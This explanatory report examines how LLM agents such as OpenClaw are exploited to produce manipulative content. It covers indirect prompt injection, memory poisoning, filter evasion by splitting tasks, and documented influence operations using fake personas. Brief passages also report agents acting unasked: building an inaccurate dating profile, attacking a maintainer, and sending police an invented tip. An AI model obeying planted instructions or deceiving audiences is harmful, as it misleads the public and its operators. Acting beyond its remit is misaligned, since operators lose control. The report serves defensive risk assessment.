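# LLM agents exploited to produce manipulative content: assessing and reducing the risk

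## What agents, open environments and manipulative content are

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop with tools, so that it reads, decides and acts over many steps without a person approving each one. Unlike a chatbot that only writes answers, an agent can look something up, send an email, and check the next day whether anyone replied. This is useful to busy people, but also to people who want to mislead an audience. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) warn in *When Agents Persuade* that people can exploit agents in "open environments" to produce manipulative material.

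### The parts of an agent

Take an invented case. A county beekeepers' association has a public forum and a social media account, and its secretary, tired of looking after both, sets up an agent to run them. The agent has five parts:

- The **model** generates the text. The association rents one from an AI company over the internet.
- The **standing instructions** are a page of plain English by the secretary: answer beginners' questions, take down spam, post a notice of each meeting.
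- The **tools** are operations that ordinary software carries out when the model's output calls for them, such as fetching new forum posts, searching the web or publishing a reply.
- The **memory** is a set of stored notes. The model itself retains nothing from one run to the next, so any continuity comes from these files.
- The **accounts** are the logins. Whatever the agent publishes appears under the association's name, to everyone who follows it.

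The association is the operator here, the person or organisation that sets up an agent and writes its standing instructions. A member who asks the agent a question is its user for that exchange. Anyone else whose text the agent reads is an outsider.

Real agents have the same parts. OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers, takes its standing configuration from a file named SOUL.md and stores its memory as text files that an administrator can open and read, according to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026). *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists among OpenClaw's tools more than twenty messaging services, scheduled jobs and a web browser that the agent operates by itself. Owners can also add "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular tasks, often written by strangers.

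### One cycle of reading, deciding and acting

A cycle begins when something happens, such as a new post, or when a timer goes off. OpenClaw's timer, called its "heartbeat", starts the agent even when nobody has written to it. Suppose a new member of the beekeepers' forum asks which treatment for varroa mites, a common parasite of honeybees, suits a first hive.

The agent "reads" when the software around the model joins the standing instructions, a list of the available tools, any relevant notes from memory and the member's question into one long text. The model then continues the text with a request to search the web for mite treatments. The agent "decides" only in the sense that the model generates words naming the next action. The software runs the search, adds the results to the end of the text, and passes the whole text back to the model. On the second pass, the model generates a request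 to open one of the pages. On the third, it generates a reply to the member, which the software publishes before anyone on the committee has read it. On the last pass, it generates a note for the memory file, recording what the agent recommended and to whom.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) describes OpenClaw as running in a closed loop, in which it takes in messages, matches each to the right conversation, carries out the task and stores the result. It concludes that the risk lies in all of these stages, not only in what the model writes. Storage is a particular concern because, as *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) points out, unwanted content that gets into the saved state can later affect the agent's behaviour in other channels and with other users. Planting such content deliberately is called memory poisoning.

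### Why outsiders can steer an agent

The weak point is the step where the software joins all the model's input into one text. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces this step in the code. Before each call to the model, OpenClaw puts a file of standing instructions, the text of any loaded skills and the earlier conversation into the context window (the text a model can take in at once). When the agent opens a web page, the page's text goes into the same window.

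A language model works by estimating which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next, given all the tokens so far. Write *s* for the standing instructions, *m* for the memory notes and *d* for a document from the web. The model generates each token *y*ₜ of its output from

P(*y*ₜ | *s*, *m*, *d*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

Every token of *d* can change that probability, and so can every token of *s*, but nothing in the expression guarantees that *s* overrides *d*. In an ordinary database, a programmer can send the command and the customer's details separately, so the database stores a command typed into the name field as a name. Language models have no equally firm separation. Developers mark where each party's text begins and train models to favour the operator's words over those of a web page. This helps, but it is a learned tendency that sometimes fails.

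If one of the mite-treatment pages contains a line telling AI assistants to recommend a certain supplier, the beekeepers' agent may follow it. This is called indirect prompt injection. A page can also mislead the agent without giving it instructions. It could falsely state that the supplier's main rival sells diseased queens, and the agent might report this as a finding. Telling the agent to ignore what it reads would not solve the problem, because the agent is useful only if its replies depend on what it reads.

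Genuine instructions can be just as hard to tell from ordinary conversation. OpenClaw's owners direct it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, objects that these channels are meant for conversation between people and were not designed to control a machine.

### Open environments, and the agents already in them

An open environment is one where people or programs outside the operator's control can write things that the agent will read. The beekeepers' agent works in a very open environment, because anyone can register on the forum, reply to the social media account or publish a web page about mites. An agent would be in a closed environment if it only added up subscriptions in a ledger that no one but the treasurer could edit.

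Most cases fall somewhere between open and closed, and operators can misjudge where. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* describes how OpenClaw checks the sender of each incoming message against a list of permitted people. This check limits who may message the agent, but it doesn't screen the contents of a page that the agent opens while working for a permitted person. *ASTELD* reports that misconfiguration frequently exposes OpenClaw's gateway, the component through which its messages pass, to the public internet, when it should accept connections only from the owner's machine.

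Agents that read such material and write to other people are now consumer products. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and on December 2 opened them to those paying $20. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that they are on by default for companies on the Enterprise plan, and that they can take on "ongoing responsibilities", such as watching apartment listings or looking for sales leads.

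The number of users is easier to state for Muse, the rival from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), dated September 8, presents it as a personal agent that acts "proactively". Meta's chief executive said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up by October 21, but only a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, some weeks after launch, a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. Muse, too, browses and sends email, though people mostly use it for shopping. Osmonbekov also reports that Meta is developing a standard, with partners including Shopify and Walmart, that would let customers' agents deal directly with businesses' agents,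 so more of what a personal agent reads would come from other programs.

Neither product's reported uses include posting to social media. As an example of an agent that writes in public, OpenClaw is closer to the beekeepers' case. Nobody has a good count of its users, because it runs on their own machines. By early March 2026, its code had 247,000 stars on the software site GitHub, but stars are a kind of public bookmark and measure interest rather than use. Franzen (2026) writes in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here* that this interest has since "cooled off substantially". However, the version released at the end of August added shared sessions, in which several people work with the same agent.

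### Manipulation, persuasion and error

Manipulative content differs from both open persuasion and simple error. A beekeeper who argues on the forum, under her own name and with reasons, that the county should stop spraying its road verges in May is trying to change people's minds, and there is nothing wrong with that. An agent that misreads a label and recommends twice the correct dose of mite treatment has misled people and may have killed some bees, but nobody was trying to gain from the falsehood. Definitions of manipulative content vary across the literature.

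Researchers define "misinformation" differently. Pierri (2025), in *The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders*, uses it only for false or misleading information that people share without harmful intent. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, use it for false or misleading information whatever the intent. The broader definition suits someone building a fact-checking system, which has to identify false claims regardless of intent, but it is little help in working out why an agent published one.

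This work contains two competing ideas of what makes content manipulative. The first, found in discussions of disinformation, is deception. Pierri defines disinformation as "intentionally fabricated or manipulated information", which coordinated groups of real and fake accounts often spread. On this view, the sign of manipulation is an attempt to plant a false belief. The second idea, found in discussions of propaganda, is that manipulation gets around people's reasoning. Jose and colleagues describe propaganda techniques as "appealing to emotions rather than reason", and stress that propaganda can be hard to catch by fact-checking, since it may consist of well-chosen true facts. Three posts that might appear on the beekeepers' forum show how much these ideas differ.

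Suppose a pesticide maker writes a fake grassroots comment in which an invented retired beekeeper calmly cites real trial results in favour of a new spray. Under the deception view, this is manipulative if a false belief about the speaker counts, though a check of the comment's claims would find nothing wrong. The case is harder to classify under the reasoning view, because the comment gives reasons and it is sensible for readers to give some weight to the word of someone they believe is an experienced and disinterested neighbour.

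In a true but one-sided advert, the maker of a mite treatment, under its own name, quotes the product's real success rate and leaves out its drawbacks. On the deception view, this isn't manipulative because nothing is fabricated, unless deception is stretched to cover any convenient omission. On the reasoning view, it depends on how the advert is written. A plain list of merits is ordinary advertising, but dwelling on dead bee colonies and telling readers they have until Friday is manipulative because it exploits their fear.

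**A fabricated accusation.** A post says that a named breeder knowingly sold infected colonies, and gives the date of an inspection that never took place. This is plain deception, but it can be written in the flat style of an official report, without emotional language. Readers who then avoid the breeder are reasoning soundly from a false premise. The reasoning view may therefore not count this post as manipulative, even though it does the most damage of the three.

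The reasoning view is also hard to apply consistently. Jose and colleagues trained software to detect six propaganda techniques, including loaded language, appeals to fear and "doubt", which means questioning someone's credibility and is the nearest fit for the accusation against the breeder. They dropped doubt from their analysis because the software agreed too poorly with human judges. Human annotators also disagreed when they labelled the news articles used to train the software. Their initial agreement on which phrases used a technique was only 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. Three experts who judged whether whole AI-written articles were propaganda agreed far better, at 0.83. The two figures come from different measures and texts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people recognise propaganda more reliably than they identify the phrases that make it propaganda.

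A usable definition has to combine parts of both views. Manipulative content is material meant to change what people believe or do by deceiving them, hiding who is speaking, or exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons. This definition covers the fake neighbour, the frightening version of the advert and the accusation, but not the plain advert.

### Who wanted it

"Meant" by whom, though? Whether a language model can intend anything is a matter of dispute, and for practical purposes the better question is which person, if any, wanted the content. Suppose the accusation against the breeder has appeared on the forum under the association's name. It could have got there in three ways:

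1. **The operator wanted it.** The secretary has a grudge and told the agent to write it. (With a personal agent such as Muse, a user who asks for such a thing belongs here too.)
2. **An outsider redirected the agent.** A rival breeder planted the story, or an instruction to spread it, where the agent would read it.
3. **The agent produced it unasked.** The secretary told the agent to liven up the forum, and it generated a scandal, which is a good way to get replies.

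Only the first two are exploitation, because in both someone uses the agent for their own purpose. The third differs from a plain error, such as the wrong dose, because the falsehood serves the goal the agent was pursuing.

Content of the third kind does occur. In February 2026 a computer science student told reporters that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him on an experimental dating site and begun screening matches without his explicit direction. He said the profile did not represent him accurately. The laboratory evidence is weaker. When Jose and colleagues asked three models for articles that were *not* propaganda, their detector still classed as propaganda 14.4% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1, 24.5% of those from Mistral Small 3 and none of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o. However, more than half of the theses they assigned came from propaganda articles, so some of the slant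 may have come from the theses, and all three models are now old.

Existing classifications differ slightly from this one. Wei and colleagues sort language models into attackers, defenders and victims, but their victims are fact-checking systems that reach a wrong verdict, not agents that then publish something. Pierri separates bad actors who exploit agents from ordinary users who spread falsehoods by accident, and the rival breeder does not clearly fit either group.

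The published post looks the same in all three cases, and its cause can be difficult to trace, as it was with an OpenClaw agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer. The association still needs to know the cause, because it determines whether replacing the secretary or blocking a web page would help.

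## Judging what an agent adds to the risk of a chatbot

An agent adds risk only to the extent that it lets people do more than they already could with a chatbot. For example, a secretary with a grudge wouldn't need an agent to post an accusation against a breeder, because an ordinary chatbot could write it and the secretary could paste it into a forum in under a minute.

For this comparison, a chatbot is a model that answers the person who asked, and that person decides what to do with the answer. Many chatbots now search the web and store notes from earlier conversations, so there is no sharp line between chatbots and agents. The most important difference is whether a person or a program delivers the model's text to the audience.

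### Two "false front" operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, dated October 8, 2026, covers two banned groups of ChatGPT users, one apparently in Russia and the other in Iran. Both published material through an organisation or journalists that only looked independent.

The Russian group ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America, nominally to study the region's Indian diaspora. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and that much of what it published was their original research. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to unnamed superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the work.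 Those fakes included "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

The group's greatest success, if its own memos are right, was a hoax in Peru. According to the memos, the group used a fake email address in the name of Lima's regional education authority to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school did hold such an event. A Polish news story followed, and then a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry. The hoax required a false sender's address and a good knowledge of Polish grievances. A language model may have helped with the wording, but someone could have done the same in 2005 without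 one.

OpenAI put the operation in Category 5 of the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation has spread beyond its own accounts. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) describes the two campaigns as the first OpenAI has reported as high-impact. OpenAI also warned that the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the memos are poor evidence for any claim that outside reporting does not confirm.

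The Iranian operation used AI for more of the writing. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and draft pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets, most of them small or medium-sized, ran nearly 100 of these articles. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago.

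The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. The comparison is useful because the same people used the same chatbot for both. Articles and comments differ in other ways, but the obvious explanation for the gap in ratings is that editors gave the articles an audience.

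OpenAI's own verdict was that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

### Fifty tweets at a time

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on people who misuse the company's model Claude, includes a smaller case from Kenya. Over several sessions, one person asked Claude for political tweets in batches of exactly 50. The person supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and told the model to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy secretary, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart ahead of the 2027 election.

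In several sessions the output came with a button for copying the whole batch of tweets, which suggests that someone then posted them by hand or passed them to others who did. The same person also used the template, word for word, to promote retail brands.

Anthropic put the campaign in Category One, the bottom of the scale, and concluded that it reached no real people. That conclusion is bold, because Anthropic also says that it can't observe an operation directly once the content goes live and then relies largely on public evidence. Still, nothing suggests that the tweets spread. The model saved this person the tedium of rewording one message fifty times.

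### What changes when a program does the posting

In all these cases, whoever wanted the content typed the request, so OpenAI and Anthropic closed the right accounts. Bans don't always work, though. Anthropic found the Kenyan account after OpenAI told it about repeat offenders on OpenAI's own platform. An outsider can steer an agent without an account. If a rival breeder steers the beekeepers' agent through a web page, the breeder never appears in the AI company's records. If the company then bans the association, it punishes a victim, and the breeder can still try other agents.

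The harm also tends to fall on different people when an outsider does the manipulating. A member who asks a chatbot about mite treatments and gets a planted recommendation is misled, but has the conversation on screen and can ask where the claim came from. When a redirected agent publishes the same recommendation, it misleads forum members who never spoke to it and who see a finished post with no sign of the page behind it. The association is a victim too, and may be the last to find out. When the operator does the manipulating, a chatbot and an agent have much the same victims, since a chatbot's output can also reach people who never used it, as it did the readers of the Kenyan tweets written with Claude.

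The delay before anyone finds out matters a good deal. Somebody in Kenya had to copy each batch and could read it while doing so. The beekeepers' agent publishes without that check, so the first person to read the text may be a member of the public. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test, one of Anthropic's models used the Philadelphia police's web form to send them an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Detecting and reporting it took two months. Bot Mutiny does not describe anyone exploiting the model, but the same delay would help someone who did.

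Agents do give AI companies a small advantage over chatbots. An agent's request to publish passes through the model, so a company that hosts the model can see it. When people post a chatbot's output themselves, the company can't see what happens to it. In "Fish Food", a campaign linked to the pro-Kremlin outlet Rybar, OpenAI could see ChatGPT serving as a "content farm" but could not confirm how the material got online, according to The Record.

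Memory can reduce the work a campaign takes. The Kenyan operator supplied the talking points, but an agent's operator can write the aim into the standing instructions once. Anthropic describes an operation, which it traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates, in which a standing file gave Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions. This is a convenience for the operator, who could paste in the same paragraph each morning with nearly the same result. An outsider gains far more by poisoning the memory, because the breeder's story can shape answers for weeks after the web page has gone.

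A batch of tweets also stays the same once the model has generated it. If a reader objects, someone has to go back to the chatbot to get a reply. An agent takes the objection as its next input and can reply to that reader within seconds, then to the reader's answer. A group linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement has already had an agent hold live conversations while posing as a real activist.

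Likes and views can feed back in the same way. Suppose an agent told to liven up the forum also receives each post's view count. If a post about diseased queens draws ten times the usual views, the model has evidence that alarming posts meet the goal, and it may generate another. An outsider with a few dozen fake accounts could produce the same result on purpose by liking alarming posts.

Agents make manipulation harder to detect because they can divide a campaign into steps. A filter has a fair chance of catching a request for fifty fake grassroots tweets because the purpose is clear from a single message. An agent promoting a supplier on a beekeeping forum might search for threads about queen bees, summarise members' complaints about rival suppliers, draft a friendly reply and schedule it for Saturday morning. Honest marketing agents routinely do each of these things. The manipulation is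 recognisable only from the whole sequence, together with the fact that the member posting the reply is fake, so a filter that examines one step at a time is likely to miss it. People can also split up a job for a chatbot, but they then have to combine the results themselves.

Finally, an agent acts under the identity attached to its accounts. A person has to supply an author for a chatbot's text, and this was the laborious part for the Iranian operators, who had to invent journalists and win over editors. The beekeepers' agent already posts under the association's name, to followers who have trusted that name for years. Anyone who redirects the agent gains the name and the followers without that work, whereas an operator who creates a hundred new personas starts with no followers.

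### What stays the same

An agent's text is not necessarily more manipulative than a chatbot's. The same model can run behind both, and given the same input, it is equally likely to produce any given output in either. An agent may have more information about a reader, such as their earlier posts, but a person could paste that into a chatbot.

People also still choose most of the aims. Anthropic says the core messages in the Kenyan case were settled before the operator turned to Claude. In a Bangladeshi operation, scripts generated fake news in batches and queued videos on a schedule, but one man had picked the party to support and the audience to mislead. In the hacking section of its report, Anthropic treats autonomy and harm separately, and a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins it found.

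An operator with an agent still has to find an audience. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that operators who can generate content but lack a credible way to distribute it are "going to struggle". Evidence since then mostly supports him. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign from China that tried to turn Americans against new data centres, and found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. The operation whose agent posed as an Iranian activist was rated Category 2, whereas the Russian one, which mostly used a chatbot to write memos, was rated Category 5. These cases suggest that automation alone doesn't secure an audience, but they are few, and the two companies that rated them chose which to publish, so they can't establish that agents make no difference to reach. Reach also doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind, which DiResta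 (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats as an open question.

An agent mainly saves a dishonest operator labour. The saving can be large, but a patient operator could have done the same things with a chatbot. An agent also gives outsiders a way to exploit it that barely exists with a chatbot, through the material it reads, and lets them reach its existing audience. Anyone running an honest agent should therefore worry most about that material.

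### Putting a number on exposure

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much reading is too much. Let *a* be the share of items that are hostile, *s* the chance that a hostile item succeeds in changing what the agent does, and *n* the number of items the agent reads. (The letter *s* stood for the standing instructions earlier; here it stands for success.)

The chance that any one item is hostile and also succeeds is *a* × *s*. The chance that it does no harm is therefore 1 − *a* × *s*. If the items are independent, the chance that all *n* do no harm is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance *P* that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

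P = 1 − (1 − *a* × *s*)ⁿ

Suppose the beekeepers' agent reads 500 items a day, counting forum posts, replies and web pages. One item in 500 is hostile (*a* = 0.2%), and one hostile item in twenty succeeds (*s* = 5%). These numbers are invented. Then *a* × *s* is 0.0001, and

- over one day, P = 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 4.9%;
- over 30 days, P = 1 − 0.9999¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 78%.

An agent that resists 95% of attacks and meets one a day will more likely than not publish something for an attacker within 30 days. If better defences cut *s* to 0.5%, the 30-day risk falls to about 14%. With the original values of *a* and *s*, a member who pastes five documents a day into a chatbot has a 30-day risk of about 1.5%, and reads each answer before using it.

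When *P* is small, it is close to *n* × *a* × *s*, so halving any of the three roughly halves *P*. An operator can lower *n* by having the agent read less, or *a* by restricting who may write to the agent. Restricting what the agent may publish doesn't change *P*, but it limits the damage from each successful attack.

The weak part is the assumption that attempts are independent. *LaCache* (2026), a paper about attacks on stores of saved model answers, uses the same formula for repeated attempts and reports a predicted success rate of 4.13% for ten attempts and a simulated one of 4.25%. The simulation drew its attempts at random from a fixed pool, so independence was built in. The close match therefore confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about a real attacker.

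The formula can overstate the risk because real attempts can depend on one another. If the month's thirty hostile items are all copies of one text that works on this agent either every time or never, and one such text in twenty works, the risk for the month is 5%, but the formula gives 78%. The dependence is usually milder in practice. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that resending a single prompt ten times to a small model succeeded at least once 93.6% of the time, while independent attempts at the same average rate would have done so over 99% of the time.

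An attacker who adapts causes the opposite and worse error, which is to underestimate the risk. The beekeepers' agent answers in public, so the breeder can learn from each failed wording and try another, and *s* rises. Suppose it starts at 0.5%, reaches 5% after ten days and 30% after twenty. The 30-day risk is then about 97%, but an operator who measured *s* on the first day would have calculated 14%. The change need not take weeks. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a set of tests on web-browsing agents, injections that succeeded on at most 4% of tasks in their original form succeeded on 31% to 95% once the attacker could revise them.

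The sensible way to use the formula is to run it twice, once with an *s* measured on fixed attacks and once with an *s* measured on attackers who get many tries. If the second result is intolerable, the agent shouldn't publish unsupervised, even if the first result looks good.

### Entry points of the forum agent

The formula treats every item the agent reads alike, but a forum post and a line in the standing instructions carry very different risks. The chart below lists the beekeepers' attack surface, meaning all the points at which someone can feed the agent text or settings that change what it does. It assumes the agent can publish on both the forum and the social media account without approval. For another agent, the middle column should list who could write at each point today, including people who were never supposed to. Rows that combine "anyone" with a post to all followers deserve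 attention first.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What the agent could then publish |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The secretary, and anyone who gets into the secretary's computer | Anything, in every post, until someone corrects the file |
| Chat channel for giving orders | The secretary, anyone else on the permitted list, and anyone holding one of their phones | A false notice to all members, such as a cancelled meeting |
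| Added skills | The stranger who wrote the skill, and whoever can update it | Adverts or slanted advice whenever the agent uses that skill |
| The model | The AI company that trains and updates it | A changed tone or slant across all posts, with no change by the association |
| Forum posts | Anyone who registers, including other people's agents | A reply that repeats a false claim or recommends a planted supplier |
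| Replies on social media | Anyone with an account on the platform | A public endorsement, or an insult drawn out by baiting |
| Search results and web pages | Anyone who can publish a page or comment on one | The accusation against the breeder, presented as a finding |
| Likes and view counts | Anyone with enough accounts, real or fake | More of whatever drew a reaction, such as scares about disease |
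| Memory notes | The secretary directly; indirectly, anyone whose words the agent records | The same false claim weeks later, to members who never saw the original |

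## Assessing misuse by the people who run the agent

An operator who wants manipulative content can instruct the agent to produce it. The secretary of a beekeepers' association, for example, can rewrite the agent's standing instructions so that it spends months disparaging a rival breeder, and the agent is then working as configured. Measures against outsiders don't prevent this, because the secretary has authorized access. The model may still refuse, and the AI company may close the account. Judging how reliable these safeguards are requires evidence of what operators have done with agents, and about a dozen cases are now public.

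### How an operator sets one up

The pesticide maker that invented a retired beekeeper to praise its new spray might want to do this daily, on many forums and with dozens of invented beekeepers. It would need the same parts as an honest agent, with different contents. A doctrine file stating the aim, audience and talking points replaces the secretary's page of instructions. Each persona (an invented or copied identity) has a file with a name, a life history, opinions and a way of writing. The memory holds rules, such as which sources to cite and which words to avoid. If an employee dislikes one post and adds a rule, the rule affects every later post by every persona.

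The rest is a timer and a set of accounts. Each cycle works as it does for the beekeepers' agent, but with one persona's file added to the text. The model outputs an action (reply, like, share or do nothing), which the software carries out through that persona's account. The software then saves a note of the action and moves on to the next persona.

Choosing which action to take accounts for much of the labour. If the company has 100 personas and each looks at 20 posts a day, that is 2,000 decisions a day. At half a minute each, they would take a person almost 17 hours.

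People often call such operations "autonomous" when only part of the work is automated. An assessment is more informative if it states who sets the aim, what triggers each step, and whether anyone looks at a post before it goes out.

### A model that chose whom to answer

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the clearest early example, a commercial operator that sold political influence to clients in several countries, all outside the United States. The operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with a persona that had fixed political leanings. When a real person posted something, the operator's software prompted Claude to decide whether a given persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, based on the client's aims. Claude also wrote the comments in the appropriate language and created prompts for image generators.

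The operator chose the clients, personas and objectives, and the model made the tactical choices. Anthropic reported that the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, although this may only mean that a fake account liked a stranger's post. Nothing went viral, and the operator seems to have preferred steady engagement with moderate political views. This resembled a state-backed campaign, but Anthropic did not confirm a link to any state.

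A filter that examines one step at a time would be almost useless against this kind of misuse. An agent's decision to "like" a post is a single word that is harmless on its own. It becomes manipulative only because the account is fake and the same operator controls a hundred others.

### Five later operations that used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations, including the Kenyan one with its batches of fifty tweets. Five others had some features of an agent. None got beyond Category 3 on the six-category Breakout Scale, and they varied widely in how much ran without a person.

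| Operation | Who ran it | What ran without a person directing each step | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared agent posing as an activist | At least four people from media outlets of an exiled Iranian opposition movement | Live conversations, and content made from stored instructions | About 8,400 posts read to copy one man's style; 51,944 messages analysed |
| Bangladeshi fake news | One person in Gaibandha District | Requests for batches of stories, and the queueing of videos | At least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts |
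| "Deadshot" | One person, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reloading of the same mission in hundreds of sessions | About 300 fake influencer accounts |
| Malaysian election platform | A technology company in Istanbul | Management of fake accounts, and the rewriting of news | About 1,000 accounts on X |
| Invented news sites | A French advertising agency | Rewriting and publication of articles | About 70 sites, 70 matching X accounts, over 250 commenting accounts and at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages |

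The shared agent comes closest to the full definition of an agent. Its operators, who had ties to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, told it in Persian that it was now a specific real activist. It went through his Telegram posts and then talked politics with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know that an AI was involved. The accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

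The operators worked in separate workspaces, each with its own long-term memory files. One of them loaded the movement's founding doctrine for the others to reuse. These files let the agent keep producing content without anyone directing each session, but a committee also approved material, and people corrected drafts and passed them to managers. The committee presumably did not vet every line of a live chat, so the conversations, where the deception was most personal, were supervised much less closely than the published material.

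The Bangladeshi operation was more of a production line. A program repeatedly sent Claude the same request for 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image prompts, so the totals in the table amount to at least 100 batches. A second program queued the finished videos on YouTube a month or more ahead. The stories promoted the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising, to rural supporters with limited literacy. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The operation needed very little supervision, but no part of the pipeline monitored audience reactions or chose what to do next, so strictly speaking it wasn't an agent.

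In the Emirati operation, the persona with the standing mission file was "Deadshot". Its mission was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement, worldwide. It was persistent but not especially autonomous. Much of its output was documents for people to use, such as profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament, reports for a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and testimony for two supposedly independent witnesses at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's report is inconsistent about whether that testimony was delivered. Its list of trends describes ghost-written testimony "delivered" in a live session, but its account of the case says the company cannot confirm that any of it reached its audience. It is safer to treat the delivery as unconfirmed.

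In the Malaysian case, much of the model's work was programming. The company used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build control panels for its fake accounts. It also used Claude to build a system that drew on census and electoral records to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Customers could set how many fake views a politician should receive, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. The panels recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but these figures are weak evidence of success because they come from a company that sells fake popularity.

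Once such software exists, parts of it can run without a language model. If the AI company closes the account, the control panels may keep working. The platform's fake news outlet, "Malaysia Pulse", would be harder to keep running, because it relied on a model to rewrite every article it took from real newspapers.

The French agency's 70 sites also relied on rewriting. The software asked Claude for ready-to-publish articles in a fixed format, and at times had it slant one story in opposite directions for different audiences. The network's politics depended on who was paying. On September 11, 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes. Anthropic saw a heavy focus on Congo and suspected a client with an interest in that conflict, though the 318 articles on the subject made up less than 4% of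 the total. No such client has been identified.

The model answered people's replies in only one of the five cases, the Iranian impersonation. In the others, operators mostly used it to produce text or software in bulk, which they could have done more slowly with a chatbot.

### Campaigns on open-weight models

Those operations all depended on a company that could monitor how its model was used and cut off a user. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't monitor that use or stop it. On September 18, 2026, The New York Times disclosed several campaigns whose agents ran on open-weight models from China.

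According to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), a summary of that investigation, the operators deployed hundreds of agents. The agents created networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages. Investigators traced two of the campaigns to state-backed groups in Iran and China, and two others to private Israeli companies. US officials and researchers called this one of the first known cases in which agents running on Chinese models had handled nearly all of an influence campaign, though they thought the campaigns were rather crude.

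The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans, posted popular memes, criticised the Republican Party and gathered nearly 80,000 followers. Three weeks earlier, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had described what is almost certainly the same network. The network had 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts, run from Iran under the names of invented activists, students and graphic designers in American cities. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) adds that the operators wrote to politicians and news outlets to propose joint content, but none accepted.

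If the two networks are the same, the reports on them don't quite agree. Meta says that AI generated some of the content, and does not mention agents in connection with this network. The officials and researchers who spoke to the Times say that agents did nearly everything, and they may well have had evidence that Meta lacked. But the number of accounts alone is no reason to believe this, since two or three people could run 35 accounts from their phones. The number of followers is no reason either, since people follow a meme account because they like the memes.

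Little is public about the Chinese campaign beyond its methods and its link to a state-backed group, but one of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, has given its version of events. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that the company, founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, built its agents on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. The agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of Israel's elections. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. He also said the agents' comments, which were meant to increase engagement with posts, had little success.

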